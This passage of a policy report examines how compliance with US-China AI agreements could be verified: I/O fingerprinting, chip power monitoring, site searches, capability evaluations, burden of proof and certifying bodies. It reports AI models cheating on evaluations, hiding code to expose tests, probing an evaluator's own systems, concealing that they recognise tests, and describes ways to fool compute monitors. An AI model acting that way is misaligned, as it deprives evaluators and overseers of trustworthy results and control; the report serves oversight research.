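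A could test the declaration by repeating part of the work. For a training run, B would store snapshots of the model during training. A would pick two successive snapshots at random, run the declared code on the declared data starting from the first, and check whether the result roughly matched the second. However, B might construct snapshots that pass this test without having done the training, and researchers are still developing tests to expose such forgeries.

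A also needs assurance that B hasn't replaced its records after the fact. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work in four steps:

1. The device computes a hash of all the data that enters or leaves. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and A cannot work back from it to the contents.
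2. A keeps the hashes, and B keeps the original data.
3. Months later A picks some hashes at random. B must deliver the matching data to a secure facility, where altered data would produce a different hash.
4. Computers there repeat the declared work on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. A's staff learn whether they match but do not see B's data.

Neither government would have to trust a processor that the other had built. Passive splitters in the optical fibre let both sides watch the same signals, so B can confirm that A receives only hashes. The device also overwrites the spare fields in each data packet with random numbers that the two sides generate jointly, so that B cannot hide messages there. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that B cannot encode messages in their timing.

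Random checks can catch even a low rate of false reporting. If a share *p* of the records is false, checking *k* records at random has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of exposing a data centre that misreports one record in a thousand, however many records it has. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent.

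The design still allows a substantial leak. When two computers run the same model on the same question, tiny rounding differences can change the answer, so the secure facility has to tolerate small mismatches. B can hide information in these mismatches, about 0.1 bits per token (the fragment of text a model produces at one step). In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Developers have begun to publish software that gives exactly the same answer every time, which could prevent most of this leakage.

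The device would also miss work that never leaves the building. B could secretly train a model and use it on the same chips, and only a small amount of output would have to cross the monitored cables. B would break its promise by starting the run without notice, even if no one ever removed the model. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want separate checks on what the chips are doing.

Nobody has yet shown that the whole device works in hardware. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The secure facility may be the harder part, and Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

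### Checking declared work from the electric current

The current a chip draws varies with its work, and a sensor clamped to its power supply can record the pattern without access to B's software. Researchers have mostly tried to recognise training by showing a program labelled examples of it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, cites two such attempts. Gargiulo and Kulp reached 97 per cent accuracy from current measurements, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent from the chips' own internal readings. Both pairs then tested disguises that were not among their programs' examples. Against a diluted form of lightweight fine-tuning, detection fell as low as 48 per cent for Gargiulo and Kulp and 43 per cent for Rahman and Tajdari. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection back to at least 98 per cent by adding a test that looks for each update of the model.

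Kimpson's method learns only the declared work and flags everything else, so A does not have to guess how B might disguise its training. The experiment used one Nvidia H200 chip and 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson also recorded undisguised training and training hidden in five ways, such as alternating it with customer work, running it alongside that work or making its timing irregular.

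The program divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored how much each one differed from the declared work. The threshold was the score that 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows exceeded the threshold.

When it had complete recordings of the declared work, the method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained training, however Kimpson had hidden it. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson had mixed into the declared text generation. The bursts lasted between five seconds and four minutes, and the median delay before an alarm was three seconds. The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

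At that false-alarm rate, 100,000 monitored chips would send A more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate for a busy chip is also very uncertain, because the chip was busy for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours. A would need a stricter rule for large sites, perhaps one that ignores alarms unless they appear on many chips at once. Nobody has tested how much hidden training such a rule would miss.

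The method depends on its reference recordings, and some of its failures are easier to notice than others. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference altogether, the monitor was in alarm during 99.97 per cent of declared idle time. This made it useless, but A would see at once that something was wrong. Kimpson then left idle time out of the recordings the program learned from, but included it in those that set the threshold. The program scored idle time as highly unusual, which raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed all 188 bursts. It also raised no false alarms, so it seemed from the outside to be working perfectly.

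A could expose that failure by having B run some training openly, because the faulty monitor flagged only 0.17 per cent of it. B could evade the monitor more subtly by training in secret while A makes the reference recordings. Adding 18 windows of training, a minute and a half in total, to the 340 windows used to set the threshold made the monitor miss training that ran alongside customer work. It still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training, so A's open test would have found nothing wrong.

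A's inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely enough to rule out hidden training. They would also need recordings from several days, because a monitor using a reference from a single day flagged 29 per cent of the same declared work on other days. They would have to test the monitor with training that resembles the declared work as closely as B could make it.

An alarm means that the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. In Kimpson's test, ordinary non-AI calculations kept the monitor's alarm on almost constantly. A would have to ask B for an explanation before treating an alarm as evidence of a breach.

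The experiment is a promising first result on a very small scale. It used a 168-million-parameter model, while frontier models run across thousands of chips. It did not include the diluted fine-tuning that had defeated the earlier programs, or an opponent who adjusted the disguise after studying the monitor. A company that serves dozens of models would also need reference recordings for all of them.

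Sensors could also serve a simpler purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the total computing work from power use and subtracting what the declared jobs should have needed. Any large remainder would need an explanation. The estimate would have to be precise, because an error of 5 per cent across a million chips could hide the work of 50,000, or about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. That precision might require a sensor on every chip, and companies would have to make and install millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

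### Searching for undeclared sites

Sensors cannot help at a site that A does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that A could mostly detect an undeclared site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, provided that B makes no effort to conceal it. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are visible in satellite images and unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do.

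Smaller sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents would fit in a shipping container. Smaller sites are also hard to find through electricity records. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for analysts to check, but between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts. The records also belong to utilities in B, which B may control.

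The figure of 10,000 chips rests mainly on one analysis of satellite pictures. Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample. The four it missed drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. His result shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but it doesn't set a lower limit on what can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that sharper pictures, several methods together or an intelligence agency's secret sources might find smaller sites.

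The figure also does not hold for a site that B deliberately hides, for example underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out such sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the commitment. At the speed assumed earlier, a site of 10,000 chips that just escapes detection would need almost eight years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so it poses little immediate threat to B's promise. It could finish a run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three days. A concealed site of 100,000 chips, or ten linked sites of 10,000, could complete the 10²⁷ FLOP run within a year. If efficiency triples every year, after three years a single site of 10,000 chips could train a model as capable as that run would produce today in about 107 days.

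For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rely more on tracking chips than on searching for buildings. If A can follow every new chip from the factory, B can fill a secret site only with chips that it already had or diverted. A thorough search at the start of the agreement would then be worth much more than the same search five years later.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers, each of which could in principle check all four claims by itself. One layer is security features built into the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one with network taps and the other with sensors for power and similar signals. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which rely mainly on people. The table shows how the layers overlap.

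| What B might do | Features built into chips | Devices outside the chips | People and intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdescribe a declared run | Each chip produces a signed record of the code and data it used. | Re-running samples gives different results. | An engineer contradicts the declaration. |
| Declare a run that breaks a rule | The chips run agreed tests without revealing the model. | A separate secure cluster repeats the tests. | Staff report that managers ignored a rule. |
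| Add a secret run at a declared site | The signed records have gaps. | Power use or network traffic is too high for the declared jobs. | Operators notice that chips are unavailable. |
| Use an undeclared site | The chips stop working without a renewed licence. | Inspectors or cameras lose track of some chips. | A builder or supplier talks, or a spy finds the site. |

Features built into the chips could give the most exact evidence because they record the computation itself. But B owns the chips and can take its time attacking them, and commercial security features have a poor record. In 2024 alone, researchers found 55 weaknesses in the relevant features of Intel's and AMD's chips. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. B also has reason to fear chips that need a licence to run, because A could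 switch off compliant data centres during a dispute. An agreement could require several parties to approve any shutdown.

External devices avoid part of this problem, since engineers can design them for security alone and attach them to existing chips. But these devices have to infer what a chip is doing from outside, so measurement error can hide small violations. Because the two layers have different weaknesses, external devices might still catch a hacked chip that produces a false record of its work, if its power use doesn't fit that record.

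People can reveal things that no instrument was set up to measure. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's report on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose regular private meetings between employees and inspectors, rewards for accurate reports, and letting staff see the part of the declaration that concerns their own work. An engineer might notice that a run she worked on is missing from the declaration. B can respond by confining the secret project to a small group of trusted people and watching them closely. That group can shrink as AI systems take over more of the research.

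Multiplying the six layers' chances of failure would be a mistake because the layers could fail together. If each had an even chance of missing a breach, multiplying would give only a 1.6 per cent chance that all six miss it. But a small, loyal team could defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, and if it included the right engineers, it could interfere with the sensors too. Adding a seventh method would not help if it failed for the same reason as the other six.

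The layers will also become available at different times. Ansari reports an estimate that tamper-resistant meters inside chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Under an agreement signed in early 2027, A could not rely on them until between 2032 and 2035. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could also get round the external devices until researchers have done much more work on them.

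The first few certificates would therefore have to rest on sales records, inspections, satellite images, intelligence and what employees are willing to say. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Until reliable sensors exist, A would have to ask B to allow more inspectors in its data centres and more time with its engineers, and B would probably demand the same of A.

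## Where the evidence cannot settle whether a commitment was kept

More inspectors and longer interviews would help A check most of its criteria, but some questions would stay open however much access B gave. A forbidden act may leave almost no trace, or experts may disagree about how to measure what a criterion limits. A criterion may contain a word such as "adequate" that somebody has to interpret. Or B may be able to clear itself only by showing A something B has good reason to keep secret.

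### Research that fits on one server

Suppose three engineers in B have an idea for a banned AI system, one that would design and train its successors without human approval, and they test it on one server with eight H100 chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of those innovations with fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier, eight chips do that much work in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of this size.

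The engineers would probably need more chips later, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. If they moved to one of B's declared data centres, reviewers checking the training code there for unfamiliar methods might notice theirs. But B could reply that a company had invented the method before the ban began, or had wanted it for a medical model. A would know that somebody in B had done some research at some time, but could not show that anyone had broken the ban.

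Scher, who works at MIRI, lists 28 mechanisms that governments might use to verify compliance with the research restrictions in MIRI's draft agreement, and sorts them into four groups.

| What the mechanisms address | Number | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Protected and rewarded whistleblowing | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations that could do the research | 12 | Review of their code by AI | Secure workplaces without personal devices |
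| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs for new methods | Chips that run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous models and knowledge | 3 | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research | Keeping today's algorithms and data secret |

Scher ranked the ideas only within each group, by informally weighing their benefits and drawbacks. The list leaves out the least promising ideas, so ranking last does not mean an idea was rejected. Five of the 28 ideas, including all three in the bottom row, are not verification in the usual sense, but they would give other states more confidence.

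Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to help most in detecting covert projects. Rewards for whistleblowers could be large. An American programme for reporting securities fraud pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher expects less from international search warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever demanded one.

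These methods work best while research needs many people. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could contribute to frontier AI, few enough to interview. Scher guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. But a covert project in which AI did all the research would have no employees who might talk, so Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

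A certifier could still check whether B had passed a law against the research, whether its laboratories had registered their plans, and whether anyone had reviewed their code. Those checks would support a certificate about B's precautions, but not the claim that nobody in B did this research last year.

### Capability scores that depend on the scoring

A limit on capability seems to avoid the problem of hidden research, because A can test the finished model however it was developed. Suppose B promises that none of its companies will release a model with a time horizon above 24 hours unless A consents. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time.

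In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in this way. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score, and in another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

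| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Result under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Pass |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fail |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Fail |

Even the first two results are insecure, because both intervals include 24 hours. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

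A treaty could specify one of these treatments in advance, which would settle the argument but not improve the measurement. Under METR's standard method, a model that cheats on a task it could have solved honestly gets a lower score, so B's companies would have less reason to stop their models from cheating. Counting the cheating as success would credit a model with abilities it may not have. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

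METR did conclude, from other test results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This may well be right, but it is an expert opinion, and B would find experts who disagreed if a shipment of 200,000 chips depended on it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with set limits and checks whether the models exceed them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI examined for this tried to cheat at least some of the time. One model was working on an exercise that was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert.

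Asking the models afterwards did not help much, because they did not consistently admit to what they had done and said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often contained nothing about the cheating either. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and as far as they know no undetected cheating has inflated a published score. They warn that evaluators may not have time for this kind of checking if developers release models faster.

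### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. Guessing would give 50. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

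Both sides of a US-Chinese agreement would have this problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Testers cannot count on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor recognised slightly fewer evaluations but disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions.

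A model's recognition that it is being tested matters to a certifier only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models change their behaviour little when they say they are being tested. A newer model may be different. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its pseudonymous author calls very tentative. When one added line told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which went from 57 to 53 per cent.

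OpenAI's researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study, published on 3 November, of whether six models respected warnings. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by between 10 and 37 percentage points. Many seem to have misunderstood the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings, but in only 23 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, but the study suggests that a certifier could not correct for good behaviour in tests by subtracting a few points from every score.

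Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, work out which conclusions survive. Let *T* be how often a model shows some behaviour in tests and *D* how often it does so in real use. Their evaluation differential is *T* − *D*. Suppose B promises that its models will act covertly against their users' wishes in at most 10 per cent of certain difficult situations, and the test finds 5 per cent. If the behaviour is 20 points more common in real use, the differential is −20 and the true rate is

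*D* = 5 − (−20) = 25 per cent.

B passed the test but broke the commitment, and averaging more runs would not reveal this. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare two models. One shows a behaviour in every test-like situation and never in real ones, while the other shows it half the time in both. Over an equal mixture of situations, each model shows the behaviour half the time on average. Evaluators can distinguish the two only by measuring the behaviour separately in test-like and realistic conditions, and for some dangerous abilities nobody can construct a realistic condition.

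A claim that a model can do something is much safer than a claim that it cannot. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, it has that ability, whether or not it detected the test. A test can therefore prove that B exceeded a capability limit, but not that B stayed below it.

One partial remedy is to adjust the model's internal activity during the test. Hua and colleagues (cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*) trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, then used this method to make it behave during tests as it did with real users. But A would need access to the internals of B's models to do this. An evaluator can also decline to reach a conclusion, and at least one has refused to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. A certifier should have the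 same option, and the treaty would have to specify what happens to the chips in that case.

### Safeguards that have to be "adequate"

Better measurement would not settle every disagreement. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the safeguards on its new model, Astra, "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes tests in which people or programs try to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not say what refusal rate would have been too low.

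Suppose a treaty required "adequate safeguards against cyber misuse", and take Astra as the case. One official might pass it because it refuses far more than its predecessor and because refusal is only one layer of protection. OpenAI also uses programs that screen requests, watches risky accounts more closely and restricts access to the most advanced cyber functions. Another official might note that about one request in twelve still gets past the model. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success at that layer:

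1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59.

The two officials could agree on every number and still disagree about the certificate.

A US government decision in June shows how strict a standard "adequate" can become. According to Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic in very vague language to treat its latest models as subject to export controls. Anthropic then withdrew its Mythos and Fable models from public release. The reported reason for the decision was that Amazon researchers had got round the models' safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg object that no leading model could meet such a standard, because people can trick all of them fairly easily. Every developer fails if "adequate" means that nobody has got round the safeguards, but any developer that wants to release a model will pass if its own satisfaction is enough,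 as with Astra.

Negotiators can replace the word "adequate" with a number. For example, the testing bodies of A and B might jointly choose 1,000 attacks each year, keep them secret until the test, and fail any model that complies with more than 20. An official could apply this rule without deciding what is adequate. But the negotiators would have made that decision themselves when they set the limit. Attackers might also invent a better technique a month after the test.

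### Who has to prove what

When evidence is incomplete, the certification result depends on who has to prove what. On 7 August, before its final assessment of Astra, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines that level as the ability either to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets given only the general aim.

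Suppose B had promised not to work on models at that level without strict security controls, and a company in B had made the same statement on the day A's certifier had to decide. Nobody had shown whether the model was over or under the threshold, so the certifier could truthfully have said that no breach was found, but not that compliance was shown. The same evidence would therefore support a certificate under the first wording and decertification under the second.

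The doubt about Astra was justified. In further tests by OpenAI, the model turned previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser into a working attack, and on 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. A certificate that required only that no breach had been proven would have been wrong for 25 days. OpenAI had acted on the doubt by pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

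B should have to prove compliance only where it can reasonably produce the evidence. B can prove that it sent a notice on time or that an auditor delivered a report, and A could fairly withhold the certificate if B did not do so. But Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities, so a rule requiring one would decertify every state with a frontier developer. For capability limits and research bans, A could state in the certificate that it found no breach, list the searches it made, and estimate how likely they were to find a breach.

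### What a clean year shows

That last estimate matters because a search that could hardly have found anything is weak evidence of innocence. Let *p* be the probability, before this year's evidence, that B is cheating. Let *d* be the probability that A detects the cheating within the year if it is happening, and assume that A never raises a false alarm. A year without detection can come about in two ways. B may have cheated and escaped, with probability *p*(1 − *d*), or it may have been honest, with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that B cheated although A found nothing is therefore

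*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

If 20 of 100 states cheat and A catches half of them, A finds no violation in the other 90 states, but 10 of those, or 11 per cent, are cheating. If A catches only a tenth of the cheats, it finds no violation in 98 states, and 18 of those, or 18 per cent, are cheating. A year of monitoring has then barely changed A's estimate that any one of those states is cheating, which was 20 per cent in January.

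Several clean years say more, provided that a cheating state cheats every year and each year's search has a fresh chance of catching it. For a starting probability of 20 per cent, the results are:

| Chance of detection per year | After 1 clean year | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 15% | 13% |
| 25% | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 11% | 3% | 0.8% |

At a detection rate of 10 per cent, B would need seven clean years to give A as much confidence as one clean year at 50 per cent. Even seven may not be enough. If A misses a site because it cannot recognise buildings of that kind in its satellite images, it will probably miss the site the next year too, so later clean years add little confidence.

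These detection rates are illustrative. Inspections of declared sites can detect violations at a high rate, as the earlier sampling table showed. Nobody has measured the rate for hidden research on algorithms, and it could be very low for a few engineers with one server. In that case, a certificate for a research ban might mean little more than that A had no particular reason to change its mind.

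The starting probability matters too. An official who is 95 per cent sure that B cheats will still be 90 per cent sure after a clean year with a detection rate of 50 per cent. A colleague who began at 20 per cent will be 11 per cent sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, so a clean year will not end a dispute between them about whether B deserves its chips.

### When assurance exposes secrets

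A could raise the detection rate by looking more closely, but this would expose more of B's secrets. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the security journal War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) considers a promise nearly the same as B's, to declare every training run above a compute threshold. To check it, monitors might examine how B's chips connect, how busy they are and what they are running. In doing so, they could also learn how quickly B can assemble computing power in a crisis, which sites do military or intelligence work, and how its best laboratory organises training. A could store the data and draw further conclusions years later with better AI.

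Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, describes a loop. B fears spying, so it restricts access, which leaves A less certain that B is complying. Opponents of the agreement in A cite this uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and makes B more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can make the loop worse, because the analysis that detects a hidden training run also reveals other information.

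The talks on banning nuclear tests are a precedent. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verifying a ban required on-site inspections, but inspectors could have spied. Early in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than the results of a technical calculation. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, so it did not need the inspections.

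A milder version of the conflict already exists between American organisations that cooperate willingly. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR also says outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to check whether its models are learning to evade monitoring. An American company would be far less willing to give that access to inspectors from China.

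Suppose state A suspects that a company in state B understated the size of a training run. The company says it reached the same result with a third of the compute because it found a more efficient method. Showing A the company's code and logs would prove this but also reveal the method. If B keeps them secret, it looks guilty even if it is honest.

The best reply is that A needs only the answer to a narrow question, and B can often give it without showing A the underlying records. Scher proposes that an AI system read the code, experiment logs and research documents and report only findings that bear on compliance. Cankaya and colleagues designed a network device that follows the same principle. Daley calls the general requirement filterability, meaning that B must be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told.

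This reply is sound in principle, but nobody has shown that it holds against a determined state. Scher notes that inspectors would have to confirm that the automated review happened every time it should and that nobody had tricked the reviewing system. The system would also have to be competent and not try to sabotage the review. Daley cites work that measured and reduced the leakage in six limited verification tasks, but still calls filterability across a whole agreement a conjecture.

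The secrecy objection is therefore strongest for commitments where the proof is in code, training logs or a model's internals, including research bans, compute limits and alignment tests. It is weaker for a chip inventory, although that would reveal the size of B's computing base. It hardly applies to a duty to report incidents or deliver a model for testing, because B can prove with a dated receipt that it did so.

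### The case against AI arms control

Michaela Dodge, a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several chip companies, reject AI arms control altogether. They argue that China wants it because China intends to cheat. They say American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. They also argue that slowing everyone down would help China catch up, since it is behind in advanced models and chips. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements as earlier cases in which only one side kept its word.

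They also think that verification cannot work, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a type of weapon. The same model can write a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design, and inspectors would find the same equipment each time. They say that computing time, model weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. According to a footnote, Claude 4.7 largely wrote the section containing this argument from a conversation with one of them, and they edited it, but this has no bearing on whether the argument is correct.

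Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access and expertise instead of pursuing agreements. Yet this policy relies on the same concentrated chip production that makes some verification possible. If governments can track chips well enough to keep them from China, they can also count many of those that China declares. Dodge and Hochberg themselves describe how buyers evade the present controls by smuggling chips through Singapore and renting restricted chips online. Such evasion weakens both policies, but it would do more harm under an agreement that also held the United States back, because denial leaves American companies free to continue developing AI.

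Daley's answer on training runs is stronger because a frontier run is large enough to be fairly visible, and the evidence appears before the model is finished. If B promised only to declare the run, what the model later writes does not matter. Daley concedes that compute will not always be a measure of capability, since models can gain abilities by calculating for longer when they answer a question.

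Dodge and Hochberg have the stronger argument about promises on how a state uses AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, favour arms control but describe the same gap. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can measure whether a military AI system will escalate a conflict or whether an officer will really control it. The understanding on human involvement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would therefore be very hard to certify.

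Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI with biological weapons, whose 1972 treaty still has no formal verification system. Verification is difficult there because the same research serves medicine and warfare, many governments and companies do it, and the necessary skills have spread around the world. Fujimoto and Benz expect AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly. They reply to sceptics that weak verification makes the danger more urgent, and that governments should meanwhile use confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. The two governments could usefully adopt such measures, but a certifier would have little to judge without agreed limits.

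The design of certification partly answers the claim that China would cheat. A country that supplies China with chips would not have to rely on Chinese courts, because it could stop the shipments. That threat works only if the supplier detects enough cheating. Very large training runs are easier to detect than research, so the threat protects a limit on them much better than it protects a research ban.

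Verification cannot resolve the objection that a slowdown favours whoever is behind. Daley accepts that a leader who expects a lasting advantage has little reason to take part, and that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The objection applies even to a compute cap that inspectors could check perfectly. It has less force against a duty to give notice of large training runs, because both sides can continue, though the leader loses some secrecy. It has very little force against incident reporting, since neither country gains a lead by hiding from the other that one of its AI agents has broken into a hospital's computers.

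## Who issues the certificate

In the invented example, the official who decides whether B kept its promise works for B's competitor, A, so B will discount any finding against it.

Other certifiers are possible, but each must meet the same four requirements. A certifier needs access to sites, records and staff, and enough expertise to understand what it finds. It must be independent, so that it gains nothing from granting or refusing a certificate. It must also be able to refuse a certificate to an important state without losing its budget or leadership.

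### The proposed International AI Organization

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states. It would cover only civilian AI, which they define as everything except AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. The procedure has four steps:

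1. Standards. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum rules. In one version, states would require licences for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ FLOP, for companies that train on a large scale, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
2. Audit. The IAIO examines whether B has put the standards into law and whether B's regulator can reliably enforce them.
3. Certification. If B's system passes, the IAIO certifies B as a whole. It does not certify companies or individual models.
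4. Response. Other states act on the result through their own laws, for example by banning imports that contain AI from uncertified states or by refusing to sell those states chips.

Trager and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which a state must adopt these trade restrictions to receive its own certificate. Penalties would then apply automatically, and a government that wanted to spare a violator would have to persuade the others to change the rules. They concede that this version would be harder to launch. If a major market left, others might follow.

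The proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states rather than companies, mainly to protect companies' secrets. An international body that examined the leading companies directly would learn how they build their models, and its staff could leak that information or hackers could steal it. Under the IAIO, American officials would examine American companies and Chinese officials would examine Chinese ones, which would keep those details from the international body. National regulators can also respond quickly and impose legal penalties, and each state can choose how to meet the standards.

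Small states may be unable to afford a capable regulator, so the IAIO would inspect companies for any government that asked. In support of this service, Trager and colleagues cite Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He compared his agency's inspections to those of a lift company, and said that a notice from the building's owner might be less credible. But his remark also counts against the rest of their design, because the United States and China would each inspect their own companies.

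The IAIO would also certify something different. A's official asked whether any run above 10²⁷ FLOP had begun in B without notice, whereas the IAIO would ask whether B's law requires that notice and whether B enforces the law. B could deserve its certificate even in a year when a company broke the rule, if the regulator caught and punished the company. B's army could secretly start such a run without affecting the certificate.

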